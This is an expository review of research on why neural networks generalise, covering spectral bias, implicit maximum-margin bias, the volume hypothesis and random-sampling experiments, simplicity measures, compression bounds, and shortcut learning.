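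Neighbouring inputs usually have similar gradients, so errors that neighbours share tend to have larger eigenvalues than errors that alternate between them. This produces spectral bias, the tendency of gradient descent to fit slowly varying components of a function before rapidly varying ones. The bias does not come from gradient descent alone, however, because the eigenvalues depend on the architecture and the initial weights. *QAPR 4 inductive biases*, a review on the forum LessWrong, notes that researchers discuss the NTK mostly in terms of frequency because functions are easy to rank that way. Other properties may matter as much but are harder to rank.

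Stopping training early leaves the slow components unlearned. If training continues until every error is gone, gradient descent in this linear model reaches the solution closest to the initial weights. Removing an error of size c along direction i adds c²/λᵢ to the squared distance the weights travel, so removing the same error adds 100 times as much at λ = 0.01 as at λ = 1. This works like Wilson's penalty on the higher powers of a polynomial, although the loss contains no such term.

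The linear picture becomes accurate for very wide networks and very small steps. In ordinary networks, the gradients change as the weights move, so K changes too. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, compared the functions that the NTK predicts with those that stochastic gradient descent (SGD) found on handwritten digits. The average test errors were close, at 1.69 and 1.88 per cent. Yet only 65.8 per cent of the SGD runs found a function that also appeared in the NTK samples. The researchers suspect this is because the NTK assumes infinitely small steps.

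When steps are large enough that ηλ exceeds 2, the linear formula predicts that the error will grow with every step, but real networks can pass through such instability and still train successfully. According to the University of Oxford's *New Study Explains Why Neural Networks Prefer “Flatter” Solutions*, these instabilities steer training towards flatter solutions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss. The linear model cannot reproduce this effect because its K never changes.

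### The order in which networks learn

*On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019), by Rahaman and colleagues, is the best-known demonstration of spectral bias in a real network. They trained a six-layer ReLU network on the sum of ten sine waves of different frequencies. It learned the low frequencies first, even when the high-frequency waves had larger amplitudes. When the researchers randomly disturbed the weights of a trained network, its low-frequency components survived better. They also found that if the inputs lie along a winding curve in a higher-dimensional space, a function that varies rapidly along the curve can be easier to learn, because distances along the curve can differ from distances in the surrounding space.

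Frequency is hard to interpret for photographs, which have thousands of input dimensions. In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (2019), Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues instead compared networks in training with simpler classifiers. Early in training, a linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixel values, could account for almost everything a network had learned about the labels. The network later learned more complex functions but kept what the linear classifier had captured. According to Lai and Jin's *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), the 2019 paper also analyses an overparameterised linear model, which fits its training data perfectly and still generalises as well as possible from a simple starting point.

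*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (Belrose, Pope and colleagues, 2024) examined which statistics of the data networks learn first, rather than which functions. The researchers constructed artificial images that shared only simple statistics with a real class, such as the average value of each pixel and how pairs of pixels vary together. Networks trained on real images classified these artificial images well early in training but lost the ability later. The researchers also altered real images so that their simple statistics matched those of another class, and networks early in training assigned them to that class. Language models similarly relied first on the frequencies of single tokens and short sequences.

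These findings describe the order in which a network learns patterns, and a pattern learned late can still be part of the final function. A network that fits random labels, for example, must have learned all their irregularities, whichever patterns it learned first. The order affects the final function when training stops early, or when an early pattern fits the examples so well that little error remains for further learning to reduce.

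### The maximum-margin result

Classifiers usually train on the logistic loss, also called cross-entropy, rather than squared error. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, an example with label y and output g adds log(1 + e^(−yg)) to the loss. This term is never exactly zero. Once the network classifies every example correctly, doubling all its outputs lowers the loss without changing any answer, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights.

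A linear classifier multiplies the inputs x by the weights w and chooses a class by the sign of the sum, w·x. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2018) proves that when gradient descent trains such a classifier on classes it can separate perfectly, the length of w grows without limit, but its direction converges to the maximum-margin solution. This solution places the boundary between the classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

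The reason is that an example's influence on the next step is roughly e^(−yg) once yg is large. Suppose yg is 1 for an example near the boundary and 2 for one twice as far away. By this approximation, the nearer example has about 2.7 times the influence. After the weights grow tenfold, the values are 10 and 20 and the ratio is about 22,000, so the nearest examples end up determining the direction almost alone.

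The proof assumes that a linear boundary can separate the classes, that the loss has this exponential tail, that the steps are small enough and that there is no penalty on large weights. Under these conditions the initial weights do not affect the final direction, but convergence is slow. The deviation from that direction shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of steps, so halving what remains after a million steps takes about a trillion steps.

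This bias comes from the optimiser itself, since many other linear classifiers fit the same data perfectly. It does not carry over directly to networks with non-linear units. Lai and Jin describe an experiment by Shah and colleagues in which a simple coordinate and a more complex one both predicted the label. The networks used the simple one even when it gave the smaller margin.

### The volume hypothesis

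A bias of gradient descent explains good generalisation only if a search without that bias would do worse. The most direct comparison is an algorithm called Guess and Check, which draws complete sets of weights at random until one labels every training example correctly. Its results depend only on P(f), the prior over functions, restricted to the functions that fit the training data.

The volume hypothesis holds that good solutions fill most of the weight space that fits the data, so it predicts that Guess and Check will generalise well. Almost any search that isn't designed to avoid good solutions should then find one. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that each good solution may occupy a small volume as long as there are many of them. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) uses the name more broadly, for the idea that, apart from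 the loss, the relative volumes of neighbourhoods in weight space mainly determine which networks gradient descent produces.

Mingard and colleagues tested the idea on 10,000 handwritten digits, labelled as even or odd. They treated each way of labelling 100 test images as a separate function, giving 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possibilities. They trained a fully connected network a million times with SGD and compared the results with a million random samples. The same few tens of functions made up 90 per cent of the results for both methods. The average test error was 1.88 per cent for SGD and 1.61 per cent for random sampling. CNNs on clothing images and LSTMs on film reviews showed similar correlations between the two methods. The researchers concluded that SGD is not the primary source of the inductive bias, although settings such as the batch size have smaller effects.

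Mingard and colleagues drew the random samples using a formula that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, because Guess and Check would never have finished with 10,000 images. In the main comparison, the formula also required outputs close to +1 or −1, whereas Guess and Check accepts any output on the correct side of zero. The stricter condition may favour better functions. The agreement about individual functions is also less surprising than the figure of 10³⁰ makes it seem. The researchers found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so two methods will produce much the same functions if they tend to misclassify the same images.

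Chiang, Ni and colleagues ran Guess and Check itself in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. According to their slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they used LeNet, a small CNN with more than 10,000 weights, with two classes of images and between 2 and 32 training examples. The network was large enough to fit the training set and still misclassify all 10,000 test images, yet the networks found by Guess and Check had test accuracies close to those of SGD. The researchers compared only networks whose losses were similar after correcting for the size of the weights. Without grouping networks by loss in this way, SGD would do much better, according to the slides.

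### Why random sampling did worse

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced the close match to the initial weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn them uniformly between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual for such a network. Large weights produce large outputs, so the loss becomes tiny as soon as the answers are correct, and SGD almost stops while some training images are still close to the decision boundary. Peleg and Hein repeated the experiment on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, with 2,000 LeNets for each method. Guess and Check averaged 82.8 per cent on test images and SGD 83.6 per cent. With the standard initialisation, which scales the weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. Rescaling a layer's weights in a ReLU network does not change its answers, so Guess and Check gained nothing from the smaller weights.

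They also ran SGD starting from networks that Guess and Check had found. These networks already classified every training image correctly, yet further training improved their test accuracy in almost all cases. Functions that generalize well therefore filled only a small part of the weight space that fitted the training images, and SGD reached them through its own bias.

The effect of network size supports the same conclusion. When trained with SGD, wider networks generalised better and had larger margins around the training images. With Guess and Check, width made little difference to test accuracy or the chance of finding a fit. Extra layers lowered the accuracy of Guess and Check throughout, while the accuracy of SGD either fell or stayed the same, so Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. They do not claim that depth is harmful in general. Deep networks do well with enough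 data, but Guess and Check is too slow to test there. If each guess had an even chance of classifying each image correctly, fitting 32 images would take about four billion guesses on average.

How the networks are grouped also affects the result. Chiang and colleagues found that under Guess and Check, wider networks generalise better than narrower ones with similar losses. Peleg and Hein reproduced this with the original correction for weight size, but found the opposite when they corrected for how steeply the output changes with the input. Test accuracy over all fitting networks doesn't depend on either correction, so it is the better basis for comparison.

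### Counting the solutions

Physicists have methods for estimating how common a rare state is without waiting for it to turn up by chance. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) uses one of these methods to estimate entropy, the logarithm of the volume of weight space with a given training error and test error. For a small network that had to separate points on a spiral, among the weights that fit the training data perfectly, the largest volume was at very high test accuracy.

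Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, extended this approach to four tasks and found that high-entropy networks, those typical of the available volume, generally did better than networks trained by SGD and similar methods. The journal version (2026) adds that the advantage is larger in narrower networks.

Typical solutions and trained ones can also differ even when their test accuracy is equal. *The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks that had learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. After the networks had memorised additional noisy examples, those sampled for high entropy kept about 95 per cent test accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent, fell to about 75 per cent.

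Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, proposed that the size of the training set could reconcile the conflicting results. They tested this with training sets of 30, 300 or 600 images from all ten classes of MNIST or Fashion-MNIST. Every weight in their networks was either −1 or +1. The smallest network, called the base model, was a CNN with 75,958 weights, so it had 2⁷⁵⁹⁵⁸ possible weight settings.

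Let A be the number of training images that a network classifies correctly, and Q its test accuracy. The researchers wanted to know the number of settings g(A, Q) for each combination. Guessing would be hopeless, since labelling even 30 images correctly by random choice among ten classes has a probability of 10⁻³⁰. They used the Wang-Landau algorithm, which starts with equal estimates of g and improves them during a random walk:

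1. Flip a few weights, typically between three and nine, and calculate the new A and Q.
2. Accept the change with probability min(1, g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′)), where the dashes mark the new values. This makes combinations with a low estimate more attractive.
3. Multiply the estimate for the current combination by a factor f greater than 1, which makes the walk less likely to return there.
4. When the walk has visited all combinations about equally often, replace f with its square root and continue.

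As f approaches 1, the estimates become approximately proportional to the true numbers. To save time, the researchers ran several walks over overlapping ranges of accuracy, and the walks occasionally exchanged networks. The researchers then found the most common test accuracy among all settings with no training errors. The number of these settings falls so steeply on either side of that accuracy that a randomly chosen one would almost certainly have a test accuracy close to it.

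The table below shows the base model's results for random sampling and full-batch gradient descent, which uses all training images at every step. The last column is the test error of random sampling divided by that of gradient descent.

| Dataset | Training images | Random sampling | Gradient descent | Gap in points | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
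| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

The accuracy gap narrows on both datasets, which supports the proposal. But on MNIST, random sampling makes 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. Gradient descent's advantage on MNIST therefore shrinks when measured by the difference in accuracy but grows when measured by the ratio of errors. On Fashion-MNIST, it shrinks by both measures.

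The trend has exceptions in the other networks. With a second convolutional layer, the MNIST gap rose from 8.3 points at 300 images to 12.6 at 600. The gap also depends on the version of gradient descent. For the base model with 600 MNIST images, SGD in small batches reached only 81.7 per cent accuracy, halving the gap to 6.7 points. Unlike Peleg and Hein, Pakman and colleagues found that doubling the width of the fully connected layer improved random sampling in most cases.

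Network size may also contribute to the disagreement. Pakman and colleagues class Yang and colleagues' experiments as having large training sets, but note that in one of them the high-entropy advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

Pakman and colleagues attribute the volume effect to simplicity bias. If simple functions take up most of the weight space and the target is simple, good solutions will have a large volume. On this view, architecture and gradient descent both contribute, and the architecture's share grows as the data rule out more functions. The experiments stop at 600 images, where gradient descent still does better in every comparison. Extending them would take a lot of computing time, as the longest run took 645 hours.

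### Width, depth and pretraining

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues, 2025) proves that the role of gradient descent can depend on the shape of the network even in a very simple setting. The task is to reconstruct a table of numbers from too few measurements. The correct table has low rank, meaning that a few patterns of rows and columns generate all its entries. The learner represents the table as a product of several weight matrices, possibly with non-linear steps between them.

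They proved that as the matrices grow wider, Guess and Check becomes no better than drawing weights without using the data. The entries of the product become closer to independent random numbers, so the measured part gives no information about the rest, as in the seven-question problem with a uniform choice of functions. Gradient descent from small initial weights provably recovers the table in the two-layer linear case, given suitable measurements. This was the first proof that gradient descent can be necessary for good generalisation.

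Greater depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so if the correct table also has rank one, almost every guess that fits the measurements is nearly right. In experiments with 5 × 5 tables and 15 measurements, Guess and Check did worse with width and better with depth, while gradient descent with linear or tanh units did well at every width and depth.

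The theorem on width covers only units whose output changes sign with the input, such as linear and tanh units, and the theorem on depth covers only linear units. The width theorem is consistent with the good performance of infinitely wide networks on images. In the matrix problem, each column corresponds to the output for a separate input that shares nothing with the others. But photographs overlap in their pixel values, so even a wide random network gives related outputs for similar images.

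Random search can also improve a network that gradient descent has already trained. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) added small random changes to the weights of pretrained language models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The larger the model, the more often such a change improved its score on a reasoning task. They then tried thousands of random changes, kept the 50 best and chose each answer by a vote among the resulting models. For models of up to 8 billion weights, this mostly matched or beat standard methods of further training using the same amount of computation, although part of the gain came from better-formatted answers.

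The same method fails near untrained weights, where solutions are too rare. In a smaller experiment, Gan and Isola trained networks to continue curves, then looked for random weight changes that improved the continuation of a straight line. They found none near an untrained network but many near one that had learned several types of curve. The fraction of nearby weights that solve a task thus depends on what the network has already learned through gradient descent.

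## Whether a preference for simple functions explains generalisation

Architecture and gradient descent both make a network favour some of the functions that fit its training data. Researchers usually describe those functions as simple, and many explain generalisation by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. The argument runs as follows:

1. Among the functions that fit the training data, networks prefer simple ones.
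2. The functions that people want networks to learn are simple in the same sense.
3. Networks therefore tend to pick functions that are also right about new inputs.

The argument fails if it uses "simple" in more than one sense. For example, a preference for smooth functions does not help with a target function that has a short description but changes abruptly.

### Measures of simplicity and the case of parity

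Theorists measure a function's complexity in at least five ways. Compressed length is a proxy for the length of the shortest program. Frequency and sensitivity describe how quickly the output changes with the input. The weight norm is based on the sum of the squared weights in a network that computes the function. Ease of learning is the number of examples or training steps that a particular kind of network needs. These measures often give similar results, but they differ for the parity function.

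In the seven-question problem, parity is the rule "yes if an odd number of the answers are yes". A small network can compute it. Let s be the number of yes answers. Seven ReLU units compute max(0, s), max(0, s − 1) and so on up to max(0, s − 6). The output unit multiplies the first value by 1 and the others alternately by −2 and 2, then adds the results. As s rises from 0 to 7, the output alternates between 0 and 1. The table compares parity with a rule that copies the answer to question 7.

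| Measure | Copying question 7 | Parity | What the value depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest program | very short | very short | the programming language |
| Lempel-Ziv complexity | 21 | 91 | the order of the inputs |
| Sensitivity (share of single changes that flip the output) | 1/7 | 1 | which inputs count as neighbours |
| Frequency (number of answers that interact) | 1 | 7, the maximum | how the inputs are coded |
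| Sum of squared weights | at most 2 | at most 165 | the architecture and the scale of the inputs |
| Ease of learning | easy | hard for standard networks | the architecture and the training method |

Lempel-Ziv complexity is fairly high for parity because the algorithm looks only for repeated stretches and misses the rule behind them.

Parity is hard to learn because knowing the answers to any six of the seven questions does not help predict the label, which the seventh can always reverse. A network that has found part of the rule still does no better than chance, so gradient descent has little to guide it. A preference for low sensitivity makes parity even harder to learn. All seven inputs that differ from an unseen input in one answer have the opposite label, so a network that treats similar inputs alike will usually get the unseen one wrong. LSTMs learn parity better than transformers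 do, so even this difficulty depends on the learner.

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that which functions count as simple depends on the encoding. The weight norm, for example, depends on the units of the inputs. If an engineer records a length in millimetres instead of metres, the numbers grow a thousandfold and the weight needed to use them shrinks by the same factor, so a preference for small weights favours rules based on that length. Counting parameters is also an unreliable measure of simplicity. The curve sin(αx) has only one parameter, α, but with the right α it can produce any pattern of positive and negative values at any number of suitably placed points.

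Program length is more robust, because a fixed-length translator can convert programs from one general-purpose language to another, so the shortest programs for a function in the two languages differ in length by at most a constant. For a function of a few hundred bits, though, the translator may be longer than the function's description. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, point out that any prior can be read as a preference for simplicity, since one can always design a code that gives probable functions short codewords.

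Experiments that measure description length must first choose a language for the descriptions. Goldblum and colleagues used expressions built from addition, multiplication, whole-number division, the number 2 and the position i in a sequence. For example, (2 + i) × i produces the sequence 0, 3, 8, 15. The probability that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, assigned to a sequence fell roughly exponentially with the length of the shortest expression for it. GPT-3 may have acquired this preference from the large amount of human text it was trained on, but untrained GPT-2 models also favoured short repeating patterns. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers cannot carry out many short algorithms, because they do a limited amount of computation per input.

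Measures of simplicity bias can also disagree about large image models. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) studied CLIP, a family of OpenAI models that match images to text. They fine-tuned one of its CNNs with progressively smoother units in place of ReLUs, which should strengthen a preference for simple functions. A score based on overall sensitivity stayed between 0.31 and 0.32, but the network's sensitivity to coarse image structure, divided by its sensitivity to fine detail, rose from 1.59 to 2.42. Chang and colleagues conclude that their ratio is the more informative measure. However, the ratio did not rise at every step in a larger CNN, and there is no independent standard for deciding which measure is right.

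Defining simplicity as ease of learning avoids having to choose a language for describing functions, but it makes the argument circular. Almost by definition, networks prefer the functions they learn easily, and this does not explain why those functions give correct outputs for new inputs.

Networks tend to learn functions that are simple for them, but these may not be simple for people. A person can state the parity rule in one sentence and apply it by counting. A linear classifier for CIFAR-10 photographs is among the simplest functions a network can learn, but each class needs 3,072 weights, one for each colour value in the image, and nobody could memorise these or apply them by eye. Shuffling the pixels of all photographs in the same way makes no difference to a fully connected network, but it makes the photographs unrecognisable to people.

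### Whether real targets are simple

Goldblum and colleagues showed that real labels are far from random by using trained networks to compress them. A network that outputs probabilities can serve as a code, in which a label with probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits. Listing the 50,000 training labels of CIFAR-10 directly takes about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes. If a network gave every correct label a probability of 0.9, the labels would take only 7,600 bits, and the scheme would save space as long as the network itself compressed to less than about 20 kilobytes. They achieved savings on CIFAR-10 and on most of the tabular datasets they tried.

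This rules out a world in which every function is equally likely, as the no-free-lunch theorems assume. It does not show that the simplest function that fits a sample is correct, or that the level of complexity a network tends towards is the best for a given task. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, used more than 20 datasets to test whether that level is best. They had a computer design a unit for each dataset, because *Neural Redshift* had found that the type of unit largely sets the complexity a network tends towards.

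The unit's response curve consisted of straight segments between about 50 adjustable points. An inner loop trained a network from random weights while the curve stayed fixed. An outer loop then adjusted the curve to reduce the error on held-out examples, and the process repeated with new weights and a new split of the data. The researchers measured complexity by adding up how much the network's output rose and fell along straight lines between pairs of training inputs.

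| Task | Networks with ReLU units | Networks with learned units |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying images (four collections) | close to the best result | slightly better on two collections |
| Predicting the class number as a quantity, from the same images | less accurate | clearly better |
| Tabular data (16 datasets) | often worse than decision trees | about as good as trees |
| Images with two cues to the label | used the simpler cue | used more of either cue, depending on the unit |
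| Modular addition and other algorithmic tasks (22) | 19.9% average accuracy | 61.5% with one unit shared by all tasks |

Learned units have an advantage over a standard ReLU because they are tuned to each dataset, but this tuning hardly helped in image classification. The search arrived at a curve much like the GeLU, a widely used smooth variant, when it started from a ReLU. It found wave-shaped curves that worked about as well when it started from a flat line, so ReLU-like units are one of several good solutions. Teney and colleagues conclude that researchers adapted network design to image classification by trial and error.

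The second row of the table uses the same images and classes as the first, but the network has to output the number 7 for a picture of a seven instead of choosing among ten options. Whether a target is simple for a network therefore depends partly on how engineers pose the problem. When networks had to output a number, the more accurate ones also computed more complex functions, but accuracy and complexity were not clearly related when they had to choose a class.

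Modular addition resembles parity, which is addition modulo 2. Its rule is short, but ReLU networks learn it slowly or not at all. When the activation function was itself learned, it took the shape of a sine wave, which suits numbers that wrap around, and in one case the network learned about ten times faster.

On tabular data, the best level of complexity differed from one dataset to the next. This is compatible with Goldblum and colleagues' finding that image-processing CNNs generalised on such data, because labels can be much simpler than random ones and still be more complex than the functions a ReLU network is biased towards. Teney and colleagues' evidence is limited to small fully connected networks. On one image collection, networks of equal complexity differed in accuracy, so some other property of the units must also have mattered.

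### Simple classes and simple functions

Sterkenburg and colleagues object that even if networks prefer simple functions and the target is simple, the explanation of generalisation is incomplete. Classical learning theory proves that generalisation depends on the simplicity of the whole class of functions the learner may choose from, whereas the Occam argument relies on the simplicity of the single function the learner ends up with.

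In Goldblum and colleagues' example of the classical result, someone compares 100 million models on 20,000 validation examples and keeps the best one. With more than 99 per cent probability, its error on new data will exceed its validation error by less than 3.4 percentage points. The guarantee holds because 100 million is small compared with the number of possible ways to label 20,000 examples. The guarantee would be the same even if every model were extremely complicated.

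However, a small class of functions need not contain a good one. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland illustrate this with arithmetic modulo 19. A learner knows that the inputs 4, 8 and 11 have the outputs 4, 8 and 11. Both x and x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) fit, but for the input 0, the first gives 0 and the second gives 9. The first belongs to the class of straight lines a₁x + a₀, which has 19² = 361 members. The second belongs to the class x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, which also has 361 members. Learning theory gives the same guarantee against overfitting for both classes, so it provides no reason to prefer the straight lines, although most people would prefer them.

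Classical theory also gives no guarantee for a network that fits noisy data perfectly. If 10 per cent of labels are wrong at random, such a network has a training error of zero but an error of at least 10 per cent on new labels from the same source. More data cannot close that gap, yet networks of this kind often predict well. According to the newer explanations, this is because the learner picks the simplest function that fits the data perfectly. Sterkenburg and colleagues say that no known theorem links low weight norm, smoothness or short description to generalisation as the classical theorems link generalisation to the size of a function class. Calling these properties "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption look like an established principle.

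### What compression bounds prove

In 2025, Wilson had already pointed to a long-established theorem about single functions. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function f in a countable set satisfies

error on new inputs ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/Q(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n]

where n is the number of training examples. Q is a prior that someone chooses before seeing the data. It need not be P(f), the prior that the architecture produces, and the network need not use it in training. If Q gives a function with a code of L bits a probability of 2⁻ᴸ, then ln(1/Q(f)) is about 0.69L, so functions with short codes get tighter guarantees.

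The formula gives a useful guarantee only for networks that compress to a very small size. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 and δ = 0.05, a network that compresses to 4.5 kilobytes has an error at most 50 percentage points above its training error. To reduce this margin to 10 points, the network would have to fit into 180 bytes. Storing the 1.65 million weights of the Inception network in the usual 32 bits each gives a margin of about 1,900 points, which guarantees nothing because an error rate cannot exceed 100%.

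In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (2018), Zhou and colleagues obtained the first meaningful guarantees of this kind for networks of practical size, but described them as far from tight. They estimated that to get a sharp guarantee for a network with 10 per cent training error and 30 per cent test error, they would have to compress it to 30 kilobytes, about a tenth of the size they had achieved. With ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, the formula above then limits the test error to about 36 per cent. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), Lotfi and colleagues improved on these results with better compression. According to Wilson, one of their bounds limits the error of a network with millions of weights to 16.6 per cent on CIFAR-10.

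Such bounds do distinguish real labels from random ones. A network that reproduces 50,000 random labels must contain nearly all of their 166,000 bits, so the formula gives a margin of more than 100 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues had proposed distinguishing real from random labels as a test for any explanation of generalisation, and measures based only on the size of the function class fail it.

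The theorem that Wilson cites therefore answers the strongest version of the objection, because it connects a single function's description length to its error, provided someone fixes the code in advance. But it holds for every prior, including one that gives short codes to bizarre functions, and it does not imply that a function with a short code will fit the data. Sterkenburg and colleagues themselves acknowledge that such bounds are tight only if the functions that fit are compressible under the chosen prior, which is an assumption about the problem. They also note that the theorem is essentially a version of a classical method that penalises larger classes. The dispute is narrower than it first appears, but it remains unexplained why real problems suit the priors that networks have.

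PAC-Bayes bounds extend the idea from single functions to probability distributions over functions, which can save bits when many similar networks would do equally well. *How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) proves that for most such bounds, the best possible guarantee depends only on how training errors are distributed among functions drawn from the prior. To guarantee an error of 1.5 per cent from 60,000 examples with one standard bound, the prior must give at least 5 × 10⁻¹² of its probability to predictors with a training error below 1.65 per cent. Random guessing on ten digits would achieve a training error that low with probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the prior must already favour good functions heavily.

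Researchers often get such a prior by training a network on part of the data, then use the rest to calculate the bound. Picard-Weibel and colleagues examined 14 published results obtained this way and found that an ordinary test set would have given a tighter guarantee in 13 of them. In these cases the bound guarantees that a network generalises but doesn't explain why, because the reason lies in how the network trained on the first part of the data learned. Picard-Weibel and colleagues view the compression approach more favourably, since its prior favours compressible networks without using the data, but they credit the idea that compressible functions generalise rather than PAC-Bayes theory.

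The bounds also don't explain why training finds compressible functions. Ebtekar and colleagues point to a proof by Buzaglo and others that a disproportionate share of a wide network's weight space implements functions that a much narrower network could compute. Random search would then favour these functions. It is not yet known whether this extends to all functions with short programs, or what it means for gradient descent.

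### Why the preference might suit the world

Goldblum and colleagues support the link between networks and real problems with evidence from many datasets. When they applied a compression bound to CNNs trained on tabular data, the bound nearly matched the measured error on new examples. This is good evidence that one preference can suit quite different problems. Ebtekar and colleagues object that such evidence cannot be the ultimate justification, because inferring that the next problem will resemble past ones is itself a generalisation from examples, and the no-free-lunch argument applies to it too.

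Their alternative starts from Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that weights every possible program by 2⁻ᴸ, where L is its length in bits, and combines the programs' predictions. They give this learner all the background information that the people building a predictor have. They prove that another predictor can beat this learner by more than a constant only if the predictor's code contains additional information about the data. This makes the choice of language less arbitrary, because any useful language is part of the background information. But no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, and the theorem does not guarantee that its predictions will be accurate. The evidence that actual networks come close to Solomonoff induction is preliminary.

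Sterkenburg and colleagues consider less ambitious ways to fill the gap. Assuming that the world is simple would make the explanation circular if this were inferred from the success of machine learning. Some of the simplicity may come from the people who select, standardise and label data. The assumption might also hold only in particular domains. They cite an argument by Batterman and Woodward that photographs have specific statistical regularities which deep networks are well suited to exploit. This narrower explanation fits the results of Teney and colleagues, who found that the usual preference for simple functions was nearly ideal for classifying images but not for predicting quantities from the same images.

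## Which cue a network uses when several predict the label

A preference for simple functions can work well for photographs in general but still lead a network to learn the wrong rule from a particular set of them. If most birds in a collection appear in their usual habitat, a rule about the background may be simpler than a rule about the bird, and almost as accurate. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset with this problem, called Waterbirds, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They placed photographed birds on new backgrounds, so that most water birds appeared over water and most land birds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a water bird on land.

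They then trained a standard CNN until it classified every training image correctly. On new images with the same mix of birds and backgrounds, its accuracy was 97.3 per cent, but in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background it was only 60.0 per cent. As with the seaplanes, the unusual combinations are too rare to lower the average much.

### What makes a rule a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on ordinary test sets but fail on out-of-distribution data where the intended rule would still work.

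Their simplest demonstration uses drawings of stars and moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network learned to classify by location, and when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than guessing. The location rule is not linear, since neither height nor horizontal position predicts the label by itself, but this network found it easier to learn than recognising outlines. A CNN could not have taken the same shortcut, because its design makes it hard to use location.

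The same review describes a network that detected pneumonia on X-rays but did badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token in the picture, and this helped it predict pneumonia because the disease was more common at some hospitals than others.

A cue's predictivity is how reliably it indicates the label in the training data. Its availability is how easily a given network can extract it. Neither depends on whether people intended the network to use the cue. Geirhos and colleagues write that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". If someone labelled the Waterbirds images "water" or "land" by the background instead of the bird, nearly all the labels would stay the same, but the bird would become the unintended cue.

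### When a simple cue displaces complex ones

The complexity of a cue in a photograph is hard to measure, so Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built artificial data in which they could measure it. They defined a cue's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces in a decision boundary that gets the best possible accuracy from that cue. Each input was a list of 50 numbers, each of which predicted the label perfectly on its own. One number was positive for one class and negative for the other, so a single threshold separated the classes. Each of the other 49 had five separate bands of values that alternated between the classes, so a rule based on it needed four thresholds.

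After training, the researchers scrambled chosen coordinates by swapping their values at random between test examples. Scrambling the simple coordinate reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Scrambling all 49 complex ones together changed neither their accuracy nor their confidence. The same happened in fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. When the researchers removed the simple coordinate from the training data, networks learned the complex ones from the same number of examples and reached 100 per cent accuracy. The networks could therefore learn the complex cues, but did not when a simple one was present.

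Shah and colleagues found the same with images that had a handwritten digit in the top half and a photograph in the bottom half. A zero always appeared with a car and a one with a truck. Four well-known CNN designs all relied on the digit alone, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4 per cent accuracy when it had only the photographs.

In a further test, the simple cue was less reliable than the complex ones. The researchers made the simple coordinate uninformative for a tenth of the examples, so a rule based on it could reach only 95 per cent accuracy, while each complex coordinate still allowed 100 per cent. The networks still used the simple coordinate and got about 95 per cent of the test examples right, even after the researchers searched over learning rates and other settings. Accuracy on the training examples was above 98 per cent, so the networks had apparently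 memorised many of the ambiguous cases instead of learning a better rule.

The researchers also proved that, in a simplified version of the problem, a network with one hidden layer comes to rely almost entirely on the simple coordinate. In *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note that the experimental evidence comes from partly artificial datasets because there is no general definition of a feature. They define features for one-hidden-layer networks and show that these networks have a simplicity bias.

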